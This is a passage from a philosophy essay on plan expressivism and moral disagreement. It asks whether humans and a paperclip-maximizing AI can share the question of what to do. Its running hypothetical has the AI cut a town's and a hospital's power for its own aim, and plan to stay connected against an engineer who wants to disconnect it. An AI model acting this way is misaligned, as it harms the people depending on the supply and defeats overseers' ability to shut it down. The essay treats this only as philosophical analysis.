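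Chappell explains the disagreement between Bob and Sally by saying that both aim at a standard outside themselves. He thinks a radically different agent could aim at it too, though not every intelligent agent has to. A plan expressivist can agree that Bob and Sally disagree without appealing to such a standard. On her view, they share the question of what to do and have answered it differently.

The expressivist can answer Yudkowsky along the same lines. He allows that one could stretch the word "disagreement" to cover agents who have nothing to say to each other. But this is hardly a stretch, since Greeks and Indians who had never heard of each other disagreed about funerals. He also claims that no "should" remains once we remove every particular standard. The expressivist answers that its role remains, because a thought about what one should do is one that settles what to do, whatever standard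 the thinker used to reach it. The paperclip machine and the pencil machine can both have such thoughts.

### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons published a thought experiment that supports the second answer. It adapts an older one by Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. The people there call it "water". When one of them says "Water is not H₂O", he isn't contradicting us, because his word refers to XYZ, and once both sides know the chemistry they have nothing left to dispute.

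Some moral realists think that "right" refers to a natural property, much as "water" refers to a chemical. Chappell's blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives a simple version of the argument against them. Suppose that "right" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates our practices of praise and blame, and that on Earth this property is maximizing happiness. People on Moral Twin Earth use "right" to guide conduct just as we do, but the property that regulates their practices is respecting certain duties, even when doing so produces less happiness.

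An Earthling says that it is right to break a promise to make people happier, and a visitor from Twin Earth says that it isn't. If the causal theory is true, their uses of "right" refer to different properties and they may both be correct, as with "water". Yet it seems clear that they disagree. According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, the core of the objection is that causal theories of reference are plausible for proper names and natural kinds but not for moral terms.

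A plan expressivist would expect this difference between "water" and "right". "Water" names a kind of stuff, so a word for a different stuff has a different meaning. But if we use "right" to settle what to do, the visitor's word translates ours as long as the visitor uses it for that too, whatever property the visitor applies it to.

The argument relies on an intuition about an imaginary planet, and its critics have tried to weaken or explain away that intuition. Horgan and Timmons defend the argument against David Copp in *Copping out on moral twin earth* (2000), and against Jorn Sonderholm, who holds that such intuitions are unreliable, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. A realist might also accept the intuition but deny that the disagreement is about what the word refers to. The Earthling and the visitor could be talking about different properties and still disagree about whether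 to break the promise.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, describes a clash of this kind, in which one community's normative word applies to killing one person to save five and another's applies to letting the five die. He argues that even if both communities knew everything about the properties these words pick out, they would still have a "disagreement in action", and for practical purposes they might as well disagree about whether they ought to kill the one. If he is right, the AI and the town can ask the same question about what to do even if they have no common word for it.

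The people of Moral Twin Earth are very like us. Horgan and Timmons describe them as somewhat more prone to guilt than humans and somewhat less prone to sympathy, but they feel both. Our intuitions about them may not apply to a machine that feels neither.

### Another concept with the same role

Two parties may use words with the same role and still be asking different questions. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, uses "normative role" for whatever distinguishes the use of words like "ought" from the use of other words. He imagines a community whose word "ought\*" has the same normative role as our "ought" but picks out different acts. In the power station case, "ought\*" might pick out whichever act yields the most paperclips. The townspeople would then know that the AI ought to leave the power on, the AI would know that it ought\* to cut the power, and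 these two truths would not contradict each other.

It is hard even to ask whether to go by "ought" or "ought\*". One ought to do what one ought to do, but one also ought\* to do what one ought\* to do. If the townspeople say that there are better reasons for going by "ought", the AI can say that there are better reasons\* for going by "ought\*". Eklund calls this an "alarming symmetry", a phrase he takes from Tristram McPherson. There could be no such pair of words if a word's normative role determined what it referred to, but Eklund doubts that facts about what moves people to act could fix reference in this way.

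Eklund's main target is what he calls ardent realism, the view that reality itself favours some acts over others. He concludes that expressivists can't defend that idea better than realists can. Gibbard's "last ought before action" is the "ought" we use to decide what to do once we know all the facts. Eklund grants that every normative thinker may need a concept with this role, but it doesn't follow that all such concepts refer to the same property.

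Eklund also discusses an approach based on minimal truth, the idea that calling a judgment true adds nothing to accepting it. A speaker who uses both "ought" and "ought\*" to express approval will call "one ought\* to do this" true exactly when she calls "one ought to do this" true. He thinks this is useless for showing that reality favors some ways of acting over others, since it reflects only that one speaker uses two words in the same way.

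That seems right, but the townspeople can share a question with the AI even if reality favors neither side. They only need to know whether its sentence "I ought\* to cut the power" answers the question they are asking, and the route through minimal truth is useful for this. If a townswoman began to use "ought\*" to settle what to do, as the AI does, she would say that the AI ought\* to leave the power on. So she can translate its sentence as "I ought to cut the power" and reject it. On this translation, making paperclips is the AI's standard for deciding what it ought to do, not the meaning of "ought\*".

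Camil Golub presents a similar idea as a dilemma. Either an alien concept is similar enough to ours to compete with it, in which case we can argue about what to do in the ordinary way, or it is irrelevant. Eklund replies that this doesn't explain why our claims should be true and the other community's false. But he doesn't dispute the point relevant to the town, that competing concepts address the same question.

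For Gibbard, the question of what one ought to do seems to be the same as the question of what to do. If someone announced that she had figured out the first and had also figured out the second, he thinks it would take ingenuity to see what distinction she was making. Risberg (2023), in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, thinks that the two questions are different. On his view, what one ought to do is a matter of fact, and someone who knows all such facts must still settle what to do by forming an intention. An AI could then know that it ought to leave the power on and coherently intend to cut it, which Gibbard's account rules out. But Risberg's theory also gives the AI and the town a common question, since each has settled what to do in the AI's situation.

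Eklund raises the possibility that the problem returns here if the AI settles only what to do\*. It is hard to see what difference that would make to the AI's own choice, since the lights go out once it has settled what to do\*, just as they would if it had settled what to do.

He has a better worry about communities whose normative concepts have no straightforward counterpart among ours. An AI could be like this. Suppose it never rules anything out, but picks its acts at random, favoring those that would yield more paperclips. It may well cut the power, but it has nothing like Gibbard's distinction between what a planner forbids herself and what she permits. It would have no view about what it ought to do, though the town would.

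### Does a machine with one aim need an "ought"?

Even a machine that rules options out might have no use for normative concepts. Suikkanen (2023), in *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution*, assumes that humans evolved these concepts because they help with planning and cooperation. Someone who is tired, thirsty, hungry and in danger can't attend to all her needs at once, so it helps to think about what she should do first. A group of hunters may all prefer releasing the traps to chasing the animals, so it helps if they can agree on who ought to do what and then want to do it. An AI with a single final aim has no competing needs to put in order, and the one at the power station has no one to cooperate with. It still has to choose means to its end, but perhaps it just calculates how many paperclips each option would yield and picks the option that yields the most.

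Whether an AI with alien plans makes a judgment about what it ought to do depends on the version of expressivism. Suikkanen describes a basic version on which judging that one should tell the truth is simply wanting to tell the truth. On that version, an AI that wants to cut the power thereby judges that it should. But this counts too many desires as judgments, because someone can want a cigarette without thinking that he should have one. Suikkanen also cites Teemu Toppinen's reading of Gibbard, on which the judgment is closer to a plan to have the desire. This fits Gibbard's explanation of "okay", since ruling out preferring an alternative means taking a stand on what to prefer. So the AI shares our question only if, besides pursuing paperclips, it has ruled out preferring to leave the power on.

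An artificial planner has contingency plans by definition, so the AI at the power station may well meet this condition. But a machine could be very good at making paperclips without meeting it, and then the town and the machine would have conflicting aims but no disagreement.

### Planners without guilt or resentment

On many accounts, the normative role of "ought" includes more than settling what to do. In Risberg's retelling of Eklund's example, the alien community resents people who do what they ought\* not to do. Lau counts blame and disapproval as part of the role of "ought". An AI without such feelings shares only part of this role with us.

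Gibbard distinguishes judgments about what one ought to do all things considered from narrow moral judgments, which concern guilt and resentment. An AI with alien plans may share only the first question with us. To judge what it ought to do, it only needs to be able to rule options out, so an AI that has never felt guilt can judge that it ought to cut the power and disagree with the townspeople about what to do. But it may have no view on whether cutting the power is morally wrong. When the townspeople call the act wrong, they plan to rule it out if they are the AI, and they also plan to respond to it with guilt or resentment. The AI rejects the first plan but hasn't considered the second, so it isn't claiming to be morally innocent.

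One could reply that the AI can plan for feelings it will never have. Its contingency plans can cover the case of being human, just as ours can cover being Brutus. For that case, the AI might plan to feel guilt about letting good steel rust but not about blacking out a town to make paperclips. It would then have its own moral code in the narrow sense, though an appalling one.

This is coherent, but the AI must do more than predict what humans feel. It has good reason to learn what makes people resentful, since resentful people may disconnect it. But even if it learns this accurately, it has only formed beliefs about human resentment. To plan for these feelings, the AI would have to ask what to feel if one is human, and it is not obvious that its interest in paperclips would ever lead it to ask this.

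The AI would also need the right sort of reason for feeling guilty. Suppose a factory pays its workers a bonus for feeling guilty about their lunch breaks. They now have a reason to try to feel guilty, but their guilt isn't warranted, because they have done nothing wrong. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem, and it arises for any theory that explains wrongness by the feelings it warrants. An AI that assesses everything by its effect on paperclips can consider only whether human guilt would be useful, which is the same kind of reason as the bonus, so its plans for human feelings may not be judgments of warrant. An AI with other alien aims might make such judgments. For example, if it cared about loyalty among machines for its own sake, it might treat guilt as a warranted response to betrayal, whether or not the guilt was useful.

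Even then, a plan for being human only lets the AI judge humans. The AI itself can't feel guilt, so planning to feel guilty in its exact situation seems to be planning for the impossible. The AI could still judge whether the townspeople's resentment is warranted, which is half of what a narrow moral judgment requires.

The townspeople have a similar difficulty when they call the AI's act wrong. They can resent the AI, but they can't coherently expect to feel guilty if they were exactly like it. Perhaps they mean that guilt would be warranted in the AI if it could feel any, as people say of a remorseless murderer. But this changes the AI's situation slightly, and Gibbard talks of exact situations to rule out such changes.

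### Does expressivism fit an AI at all?

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, argues that the familiar forms of expressivism fit AI badly. According to Lu, an AI with its own ethics, and not merely rules its designers gave it, would need to derive moral principles by its own reasoning, intend to act on them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. Lu defines these capacities by what they enable a system to do, and doesn't require consciousness or feelings. The argument is about possible future systems, since Lu holds that current language models lack these capacities.

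Emotivism holds that moral judgments express emotions, and other familiar views hold that they express attitudes or desires. Lu points out that an AI could have all three capacities without having emotions or desires. Lu also argues that even if we keep part of expressivism by treating an AI's utterance of "Genocide is wrong" as a command or a wish and not an assertion, we would still need to explain what makes it a command, and both sides of the debate do this by appealing to the speaker's state of mind. Lu finds a similar problem for the rival view that moral judgments are beliefs, since an AI might not have beliefs in the human sense either.

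This is a good argument against extending Ayer's emotivism to machines, but it is much weaker against plan expressivism, because Lu's own account of moral intention supplies most of what Gibbard needs. Lu describes a moral intention as a "plan-like" state that commits an agent to a future course of action. Someone can intend to keep a promise with little desire to do so, and Lu thinks an AI could likewise have moral intentions without any feelings or desires.

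Gibbard couldn't use Lu's definition as it stands, because Lu defines a moral intention as an intention to act for a moral reason, and a theory that explains moral judgment as planning can't begin with plans that already have moral content. Without that content, an intention is a commitment to one course of action that rules out others. Such a commitment still requires no feelings, though it does require something like preferences, which the AI has if it ranks its options and the ranking guides what it does.

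Lu's argument is stronger against Gibbard's account of narrow moral judgments, since these are about guilt and resentment. Plan expressivism's account of "ought" therefore fits an AI without feelings fairly well, but its account of "wrong" fits badly.

### Deciding what the AI means

It may not be a plain matter of fact whether the AI means "ought". In *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), Gibbard argued that claims about meaning are themselves normative, in response to a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. A person has used the word "plus" only finitely many times, and infinitely many rules fit everything she has done. One is addition, and another, which Kripke called "quus", matches addition for all the sums she has worked out but gives 5 for larger ones. Her past use doesn't determine which rule she has been following. If Gibbard is right, to say that she means addition is partly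 to plan how to use the word or what standards to hold her to.

Schroeder (2018), in *Convergence in Plan*, points out that if accepting a theory of meaning partly involves adopting a plan for using words, then accepting expressivism partly involves adopting a plan for using words like "ought". Other speakers may plan to use these words to state facts. One of them could sincerely say that stealing is wrong and feel no inclination to avoid stealing. Expressivists will say that she doesn't understand the word "wrong", but on this view her mistake is in her planning, and she may know everything about how people use the word.

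Suppose an engineer thinks the AI ought not to cut the power, and the AI says, "I ought to cut the power." She could take its "ought" to mean what she means by the word, or to mean "yields the most paperclips". The AI has only ever applied the word to acts that yield the most paperclips, so both translations fit everything it has said. If claims about meaning are plan-laden, her choice between them is partly a plan. If she chooses the first, she plans to treat the AI's sentence as contradicting her view. If she chooses the second, she plans to treat it as a report about paperclips, which she can accept without yet deciding what to do.

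She can't translate however she likes. Schroeder notes that it would be absurd, not just unusual, to take "steal" to mean "give a gift". He compares plans for using words with strategies for tic-tac-toe. Several opening replies are equally good, but many later moves are bad for anyone who wants to avoid losing. Similarly, anyone who wants to communicate has to rule out most possible meanings of a word. A few may remain, but further use can narrow them down. Schroeder suggests that before modern chemistry there may have been more than one reasonable plan for using "water" in unfamiliar cases, and that there is less freedom now.

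For further evidence, the engineer might tell the AI that cutting the power would yield the most paperclips but that it ought not to do it. If the AI responds as though she had contradicted herself, the paperclip translation is probably better. If it understands her as ruling out the option and still refuses to rule it out, "ought" is the better translation. This is Moore's test, with the AI as the competent speaker. She can also check whether the AI acts because of its conclusions about what it "ought" to do. If it regularly reaches such a conclusion and then does something else with no sign of conflict, the word does not have the role that Gibbard describes.

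Schroeder is not sure that expressivists and their opponents can reasonably keep disagreeing once each side knows how the other uses the words. It isn't reasonable, for example, to keep insisting that "Mary" refers to someone other than the person everyone else is talking about. Similarly, one translation of the AI's "ought" might come to be clearly better than the others. If none does, the right translation may depend on the engineer's purposes. She can translate "ought" as "yields the most paperclips" and lose nothing if she only wants to know when the power will go off, but she has to translate it as her own "ought" if she wants to tell the AI that it has reached the wrong conclusion about what to do.

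## Can a human plan for the situation of being the AI?

If the engineer translates the AI's "ought" as her own, she contradicts the AI when she says that it ought to leave the power on. On Gibbard's account, her judgment is a plan to leave the power on if she is the AI. By Worsnip's test, she and the AI disagree only if they are planning for the same case. Whether they disagree therefore depends on which case she is planning for, and on how many of her own characteristics she can keep in it.

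### Why the engineer can't stay herself

An agent's situation includes who the agent is, so the engineer can't plan for the AI's situation by planning what to do if she herself were at the controls. The AI could accept that plan and still plan to cut the power when it is at the controls.

Daskal shows that the same trouble arises if we let a planner keep only her own "mental constitution", meaning roughly her basic preferences and dispositions. Suppose two townspeople condemn the blackout, each planning for the AI's circumstances but with her own constitution. They are planning for different cases, so they don't even agree with each other. A third person who shared the AI's constitution and approved of the blackout would be planning for yet another case, and wouldn't disagree with either of them.

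The engineer therefore has to plan for being the AI with everything that is true of it, including its final aim. Daskal rejects one reason to doubt that anybody can do this. The economist John Harsanyi proposed judging social arrangements by imagining oneself with each person's preferences and character, and John Rawls objected that nobody could combine such different perspectives into one assessment. Gibbard's planner doesn't face this problem, since she takes up only one perspective for each situation.

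The engineer's plan also seems idle because she could never turn out to be the AI. Gibbard calls such planning a rehearsal for life, in which we decide what to do before we have to do it. It is hard to see what the engineer would be rehearsing for, though people may simply have come to find such planning interesting.

If the AI isn't conscious, there may be no perspective to take up. Michael Ridge has used a similar point against Gibbard, as Shea reports in *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack*. There is nothing it is like to be a state or a corporation, so Ridge thinks that nobody could find herself in its circumstances or plan for them. His argument seems to require too much of planning. To settle what to do if she is the AI, the engineer needs to know its options and their consequences, but not how it feels to choose between them, if it feels like anything.

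### Does she have to plan by the AI's aim?

When a human plans for the situation of being the AI, the AI's final aim is part of that situation. She can treat the aim as one more fact about the circumstances, like the voltage, or she can let it determine what counts in favour of an option.

Gibbard gives the example of a binge drinker who knows on Wednesday that compulsion will drive him to drink on Saturday. He can still decide on Wednesday not to get drunk in that situation, although he can't make himself stick to that decision. His craving is part of the situation he is planning for, but he doesn't count it as a reason to drink. The engineer can plan in the same way: "If I am a machine that wants only paperclips, and I can get more by cutting off the town, leave the power on."

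If she were exactly like the AI, she would cut the power, but that is a prediction, like one the drinker can make about Saturday. Kurth (2014), in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, distinguishes predicting from planning in the case of Mortis, a psychopath whom Daskal invented and who would still prefer to murder after ideal reflection. We can ask what we would plan if we were Mortis, and answer "murder" without endorsing it. We can also ask what to plan for the case of being Mortis. Kurth doesn't rule out "murder" as the answer to this second question too, because Gibbard says very little about planning for agents who have monstrous preferences and can't see what is wrong with them.

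The drinker also has other concerns, such as his health, that support his decision on Wednesday. The AI has no such concerns, and Daskal has an argument that this matters. He starts from Gibbard's example of Socrates in prison, who must choose between drinking the hemlock and escaping. Socrates's wife, Xanthippe, is planning for the case of being him. Suppose that, after considering everything relevant vividly and calmly, Socrates would choose to drink and Xanthippe would choose to flee. Gibbard lets her follow her own idealized judgment, so she plans to flee if she is Socrates.

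Daskal asks how this plan can guide anyone in the cell. If the plan is to follow "an idealized version of my actual self", Socrates can't tell who that is. The plan is like the advice to buy low and sell high, which doesn't help an investor who can't tell whether today's price is low. If the plan names Xanthippe instead, Socrates knows whom to follow but not why he should trust her judgment over his own. Daskal concludes that when we plan for someone's situation, we should defer to that person's own idealized judgment, unless the person could recognize somebody else as a better adviser. Mortis couldn't recognize anyone as a better adviser, so Daskal accepts that murder is the thing to do if one is Mortis. By the same reasoning, the thing to do if one is the AI is to cut the power.

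Gibbard finds this much deference alienating, because a person's own view of murder would then count only as far as Mortis could share it. Daskal replies that someone who plans for being Mortis is planning for being someone alien to herself, so she should expect to feel alienated.

That is a fair reply, but his argument doesn't force the engineer to plan by the AI's aim. She plans simply to leave the power on, and the AI knows which switch that involves, so her plan isn't vague like "buy low". The AI lacks only a reason, by its own standards, to carry the plan out. Daskal assumes that a good plan for an agent's situation must be one whose point the agent could see. This is close to Bernard Williams's view that an agent's reasons depend on what already motivates it. But the assumption is itself a view about what to do if one is the AI, so plan expressivism lets the engineer accept or reject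 it.

### Three versions of the blackout

Suppose the engineer can disconnect the AI without interrupting the supply, and the AI has plans for being her as well as for being itself. The two of them then have plans for two contingencies, being a townsperson and being the AI.

| Version | Plans for being a townsperson (the engineer) | Plans for being the AI | Do their aims conflict tonight? | Do they disagree about what the AI ought to do? |
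|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each plans by her or its own aims | Engineer: disconnect the AI. AI: leave it connected. | Engineer: leave the power on. AI: cut the power. | Yes | Yes |
| Both plan by the aims of whoever is acting | Both: disconnect the AI. | Both: cut the power. | Yes | No |
| Both want the power on tonight | Tonight, both: leave the AI connected. Another night, engineer: disconnect it; AI: leave it connected. | Tonight, both: leave the power on. Another night, engineer: leave it on; AI: cut it. | No | Yes, about the other night |

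When the engineer and the AI each plan by their own aims, their aims conflict over whether the lights stay on, and they also disagree in plan about what to do if one is the AI. The two are easy to confuse, but the engineer would still disagree with the AI's plan if she had no way of stopping it. They also disagree about what she should do, since the AI thinks she ought to leave it connected.

In the second version, the engineer thinks that each agent's reasons come from that agent's own aims. She plans to cut the power if she is the AI, and to disconnect the AI before it can do so if she is herself. The AI has the same plans for both situations. They agree about what each of them ought to do, yet each will do its best to defeat the other. So a conflict of aims, however serious, need not involve disagreement in plan.

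This engineer can fight the AI, but she can't say that it ought to leave the power on. On Gibbard's present view of wrongness, she can't call the blackout wrong either. She might still try to criticize the AI by planning to cut the power, and to feel guilty about it, if she is the AI. But the AI has nothing to feel guilty about by its own standards, and Daskal argues that if we plan someone's actions by that person's standards, we should plan the person's feelings by them too.

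Their agreement also depends on the AI using the engineer's aims when it plans for being her. If it planned for every contingency to maximize paperclips, it would think she ought to leave it connected. They would then disagree about what she ought to do, though they would still agree about what the AI ought to do.

In the third version, a fault has joined the factory's supply to the town's, so the factory can run tonight only if the town has power. The AI wants the power on to make paperclips, and the engineer wants it on for her neighbours, so what they want tonight doesn't conflict. But they already disagree, much as Brutus and Caesar did, because they have incompatible plans for a night without the fault. They would disagree even if nobody ever repaired the fault, because contingency plans also cover situations that never occur. Years of uninterrupted supply would therefore not show that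 the AI agreed with the town.

### Deciding that the AI leave the power on

On the form of plan expressivism that Bernard adapts, the engineer decides for the AI without having to plan for being it. In *Deciding for Others*, Ayars (2022) proposes this theory partly because she thinks Gibbard's account gets the subject of the judgment wrong. My belief that Zoe is nervous is about Zoe, but my belief that I would be nervous if I were Zoe is partly about me. Similarly, the engineer's judgment seems to be about the AI alone, but Gibbard's account treats it as a plan for the engineer herself.

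Ayars also thinks Gibbard conflates judgments that a person can hold separately. She imagines an egomaniac who thinks everyone, in every situation, should do what is best for him. Such a man in the town would accept that if he is the AI, he should do what is best for the AI. But he knows he isn't the AI, so he thinks the AI should do what is best for him. Gibbard's theory seems to treat these two judgments as the same plan. Ayars concedes that this isn't decisive, since philosophers sometimes argue that two judgments are the same even though a person seems able to accept one without the other.

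Ayars starts with choices people delegate. Suppose you know a restaurant's menu better than your friend does, and she asks you to choose for her. You consider her tastes and budget and tell her, "You should get the burrito." If all goes well, your decision leads her to intend to order it, just as her own decision would. Ayars argues that "should" means the same thing when nobody has asked for a decision, so it expresses the same state of mind then too.

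This explains why we can think that a stranger should leave her marriage and yet feel no urge to help her do it. Our decision that she leave is for her to carry out, so it is meant to motivate her, not us. The engineer can likewise decide that the AI leave the power on without being moved to do anything herself.

The AI will ignore her decision, but Ayars doesn't think this makes the decision defective. She compares it to a true belief that never guides anyone's action, and notes that Gibbard also has to allow for ineffective plans, such as the drinker's. She suggests requiring only that nothing would prevent the decision from guiding action if the occasion arose. A woman can decide that her husband stop cheating, even knowing that he won't, because he is able to stop. The AI is also able to leave the switches alone, although it never will, given what it wants.

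On this theory, the two sides in the blackout case have made conflicting decisions about the AI. They conflict in the same way as two incompatible decisions made by one person, so we no longer have to ask whether the two sides are planning for the same case.

The engineer still has to settle whether to choose for the AI by its taste for paperclips, as you chose your friend's dinner by her tastes. Bernard thinks we usually go by other people's tastes when deciding what they should eat, but not by an amoralist's when deciding whether he should kill. The idea of deciding for others doesn't determine which of these cases the AI's resembles.

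If she goes by the AI's aim, she faces a difficulty she didn't have on Gibbard's account, because Ayars requires decisions to be jointly realizable. When one burrito is left, you can't coherently tell your friend to have it and then order it yourself. By the same rule, the engineer is incoherent in the second version in the table, where the two sides agree in plan and fight anyway.

Ayars acknowledges that this may seem too strict. A burglar can apparently think that the homeowner should call the police and that he himself should cut her phone line. Ayars suggests that the burglar means, or ought to mean, that she should *try* to call them and that he should *try* to stop her, since they can both try. The engineer could similarly judge that the AI ought to try to cut the power and that she ought to try to prevent it. This reading works well enough for contests, where neither side controls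 the outcome.

### When the AI won't do what it ought to do

Shea argues that the requirement of joint realizability goes wrong when one person has to make up for another's failure, as Ann does when Bob won't visit their great-aunt.

The same problem can arise with the power station. Suppose the hospital has a generator that can run only while the main supply is off. The engineer judges that the AI ought to leave the power on. She knows that it won't, so she also judges that she ought to run the generator. The AI can't leave the power on while she runs the generator, so on Ayars's theory her judgments are incoherent. Yet she has to run the generator because the AI isn't going to do what it ought to do. Appealing to trying doesn't help here, since the AI doesn't need to *try* to leave the power on and only has to leave the switches alone.

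One could reply that the engineer's second judgment is conditional: she ought to run the generator *if* the AI cuts the power. This decision and the decision that the AI leave the power on can both be carried out. Shea answers that once we learn that Bob won't visit, we conclude without any "if" that Ann should, and we still think that Bob should. The engineer would reason the same way once she was sure that the AI would cut the power.

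The AI ought to leave the power on even when it is about to cut it. Otherwise it could escape any criticism by announcing its plans in advance. So we can't explain the two judgments by saying that they concern different circumstances, one in which the AI does as it ought and one in which it doesn't. Shea also considers a theory from linguistics on which the truth of an "ought" claim depends on which facts the speaker holds fixed. We might hold Bob's absence fixed when talking about Ann, but not when talking about Bob. However, that theory explains "ought" in descriptive terms, so Ayars would first have to show how decisions could vary in the same way.

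Gibbard avoids this version of the problem. On his account, the engineer has one plan for being the AI and another for being herself. The two plans never conflict, because she can't be both at once and a conditional plan counts as carried out when its condition isn't met.

But Shea has a second case, which is a problem for Gibbard as well. Claire's uncle is in hospital, and it would be best if she drove there to see him. She could, but she always ends up at the spa next door. She can phone him from home, but there is no signal anywhere near the hospital. Claire should visit, but she won't, so perhaps she should stay at home and call.

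Philosophers disagree about that last step. *Actualists* think a person should do something if it is better than what would happen if she didn't, so they say that Claire should visit and also that she should stay home and call. *Possibilists* think she should do something only if it is part of the best course open to her, so they say only that she should visit. Gibbard and Ayars have to call actualists incoherent, since nobody can coherently plan for Claire to do both. Shea objects that a theory of what "should" means ought not to depend on settling this dispute.

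The engineer may face the same question about the AI. Suppose it will black out the whole town unless it blacks out only the houses, sparing the hospital. She thinks it ought to leave everything on. If she is an actualist, she also thinks it ought to black out only the houses, because this is better than what it would otherwise do. But she can't plan to do both in the AI's situation. Shea mentions a possible repair, which is to make plans relative to sets of options. The engineer could plan to leave everything on when choosing from all the AI's options, and to black out only the houses when leaving everything on is excluded. This seems a sensible change, though Shea points out that plan expressivists would have to take account of the dispute between actualists and possibilists in saying what planning is.

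Bernard's version of Ayars's theory handles the generator case. The engineer and the AI aren't coordinating, so the engineer's intention to run the generator needn't be consistent with the AI's intentions. Bernard can also explain why it seemed incoherent to promise your friend the last burrito and then order it. People who dine together are coordinating, so a decision about who gets what is meant to produce shared intentions, which must be consistent. But his change doesn't help with the case of the houses and the hospital, because the AI couldn't consistently intend both to leave everything on and to black out only the houses.

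Deciding for others has a further advantage when there is more than one AI. Suppose two AIs each control half the grid, and running only half of it would wreck the hospital's equipment. The engineer might judge that the two together ought to leave the power on, without thinking that either ought to do so whatever the other does. Gibbard would have to say what situation the engineer is planning for, and Shea points out that nobody can be two agents at once. Ayars's view seems to handle this case better, since the engineer can make one decision for the pair.

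## Can humans coherently call the AI mistaken?

The engineer concludes that the AI ought to leave the power on, whether she plans for being the AI or decides on its behalf. The AI concludes that it ought to cut the power. She will probably want to add that the AI is mistaken, but it isn't obvious that she can say this if expressivism is true. We usually think that a belief is false because the world isn't as the belief represents it, but according to expressivists, a judgment about what to do doesn't represent the world.

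### From rejecting a plan to calling it false

Many recent expressivists answer that the word "false" commits us to less than this. The sentence "Cats are mammals" is true if and only if cats are mammals, and the same pattern holds for almost any sentence that makes a statement. Some philosophers explain the pattern by a correspondence between true sentences and parts of the world. Defenders of minimal truth think there is nothing more to know about truth than this pattern, so calling a judgment false adds nothing to rejecting it. The word "true" is still useful, since it lets someone agree with everything Sally said without repeating it.

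The engineer can now infer from her plan that the AI is mistaken. The AI judges that it ought to cut the power. She plans to leave the power on if she is the AI, and nobody could coherently combine that plan with the AI's judgment, so she rejects the judgment. Rejecting it means calling it false, and anyone who makes a false judgment is mistaken.

How much a person has to plan in order to call the AI mistaken depends on which of its judgments she rejects. The AI's judgment "I ought to cut the power" rules out leaving it on, so a neighbour who thinks either course is okay can call that judgment false. But the AI also judges that it is okay to cut the power, and the neighbour agrees. To call this second judgment false, a person has to rule out cutting the power, as the engineer does.

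Simon Blackburn calls this approach quasi-realism. A quasi-realist starts from attitudes or plans and tries to show that people who have them are entitled to talk much as realists do, about moral truths and moral errors.

Gibbard mostly accepts minimal truth. In his 2022 replies he agrees that to call something true is chiefly to agree with it, but he doesn't count every reasonable claim as fully true or false. If Ann says that the keys might be on the shelf, she may be right to say so, given what she knows, even though they are in the car. But someone who knew where the keys were would have no use for her claim, so Gibbard doesn't think it is fully true or false. "The AI ought to cut the power" does qualify, because anyone who had decided what to do in every possible situation would either accept it or reject it. Gibbard is warier of the word "fact". He once thought it worked like "true",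 but he now finds that calling a moral claim a fact is often a way of bludgeoning people, and he would keep the word for what belongs on a newspaper's news pages rather than its opinion page. So on his view the engineer may call the AI's judgment false, but he would prefer that she not say the facts are against it.

### What the AI gets wrong

The AI has the facts and its plans are consistent, so the engineer isn't accusing it of ignorance or confusion. If she has translated its "ought" correctly, she isn't accusing it of misusing the word either.

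Gibbard wrote in his 2003 book that a crazy plan can come from "vastly mistaken views of what, in itself, is good", even without defective concepts, bad logic or false beliefs about nature. Peter Railton quotes the passage in *Expressivism and Objectivity* (2022). If the AI is mistaken, its mistake is to treat paperclips as worth pursuing for their own sake and to give the town no weight.

Humans can disagree in the same way, as Moore's two people do over pleasure. Gibbard's example is an egoist, who gives other people's interests no weight of their own, and someone who does give them such weight. On his account, each can call the other's view false without claiming that the other made an error she could find by checking her work.

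### Wrong even if everyone approved

Suppose the AI spends ten years persuading the town that paperclips matter more than heat, light or hospital patients, and succeeds. Everyone then approves of the next blackout, although it harms them as much as ever. The engineer can ask today what to do if she is the AI in that converted town. If her answer is still to leave the power on, she thinks that the AI ought not to cut it even if everyone approves. Her verdict doesn't depend on whether anyone in that town approves, including herself, since she may be one of the converts.

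Her plan can also cover the AI's approval of the blackout. She plans not to cut the power even if she were to have the AI's aim and judge the blackout fine, so she doesn't think the AI's approval makes it fine. Schroeter and Schroeter give the example of two gods. Hera plans to maximize pleasure in every situation, including that of being Zeus, while Zeus plans to maximize glory. Hera therefore thinks Zeus is wrong about what he ought to do, even if his judgment is sincere.

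A neighbour might instead say that the blackout is wrong and mean only "wrong by our standards". If he means the town's standards at the time of the blackout, he has to say that the blackout will be fine once the AI has converted everyone. If he means the town's standards today, he can condemn the later blackout, but the converts can reply that it is fine by *their* standards. He has no reason to deny this, since both remarks are true. The engineer does contradict the converts, because her plan for the same case is incompatible with theirs.

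A survey of the town could also settle the neighbour's question, but the engineer could read it and still wonder what the AI ought to do. Railton finds this point in a 1950 paper by Charles Stevenson. If a man is torn over whether an act would be wrong and asks himself instead whether he disapproves of it, he will at best learn his own state of mind, and he will still have to decide what to do.

Approval can still matter. If the townspeople wanted a dark night to watch a meteor shower, and the hospital had its own supply, the engineer might well plan to switch off the lights. Gibbard separates the cases with an example about asparagus, which he can't stand and his wife loves. He plans to love it for the case of being her, with her tastes, but he plans to abhor torture even for the case of being someone who delights in it. His conviction that torture isn't a matter of taste consists in having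 a plan that stays the same when the taste changes. The engineer treats the blackout as Gibbard treats torture. A critic may say that the verdict's independence from approval is then just another feature of her plans. The expressivist agrees, and thinks this is what people mean when they say that something would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it.

### Is "mistaken" just "I am against it"?

The engineer's accusation is more than a statement of opposition, though it may still look like one. She is expressing her plan, not reporting it, and opposition alone wouldn't justify calling the AI mistaken. The egoist in the town also opposes the blackout, but thinks the AI is right to attempt it.

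A deeper worry comes from the history of the theory. A. J. Ayer held that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states no more than "You stole that money" spoken in a tone of horror. He concluded that moral judgments have no validity, and he granted that his view was radically subjectivist. If plan expressivism descends from Ayer's theory, perhaps the engineer's "mistaken" is only a tone of horror too. Railton tests this by listing three marks of an objective subject:

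- Judgments in it meet or fail some standard of truth or correctness.
- The standard doesn't depend on any person's or group's perspective, interests or opinions.
- People have methods of testing their judgments against it, so that they can try to settle disputes in a way that isn't arbitrary.
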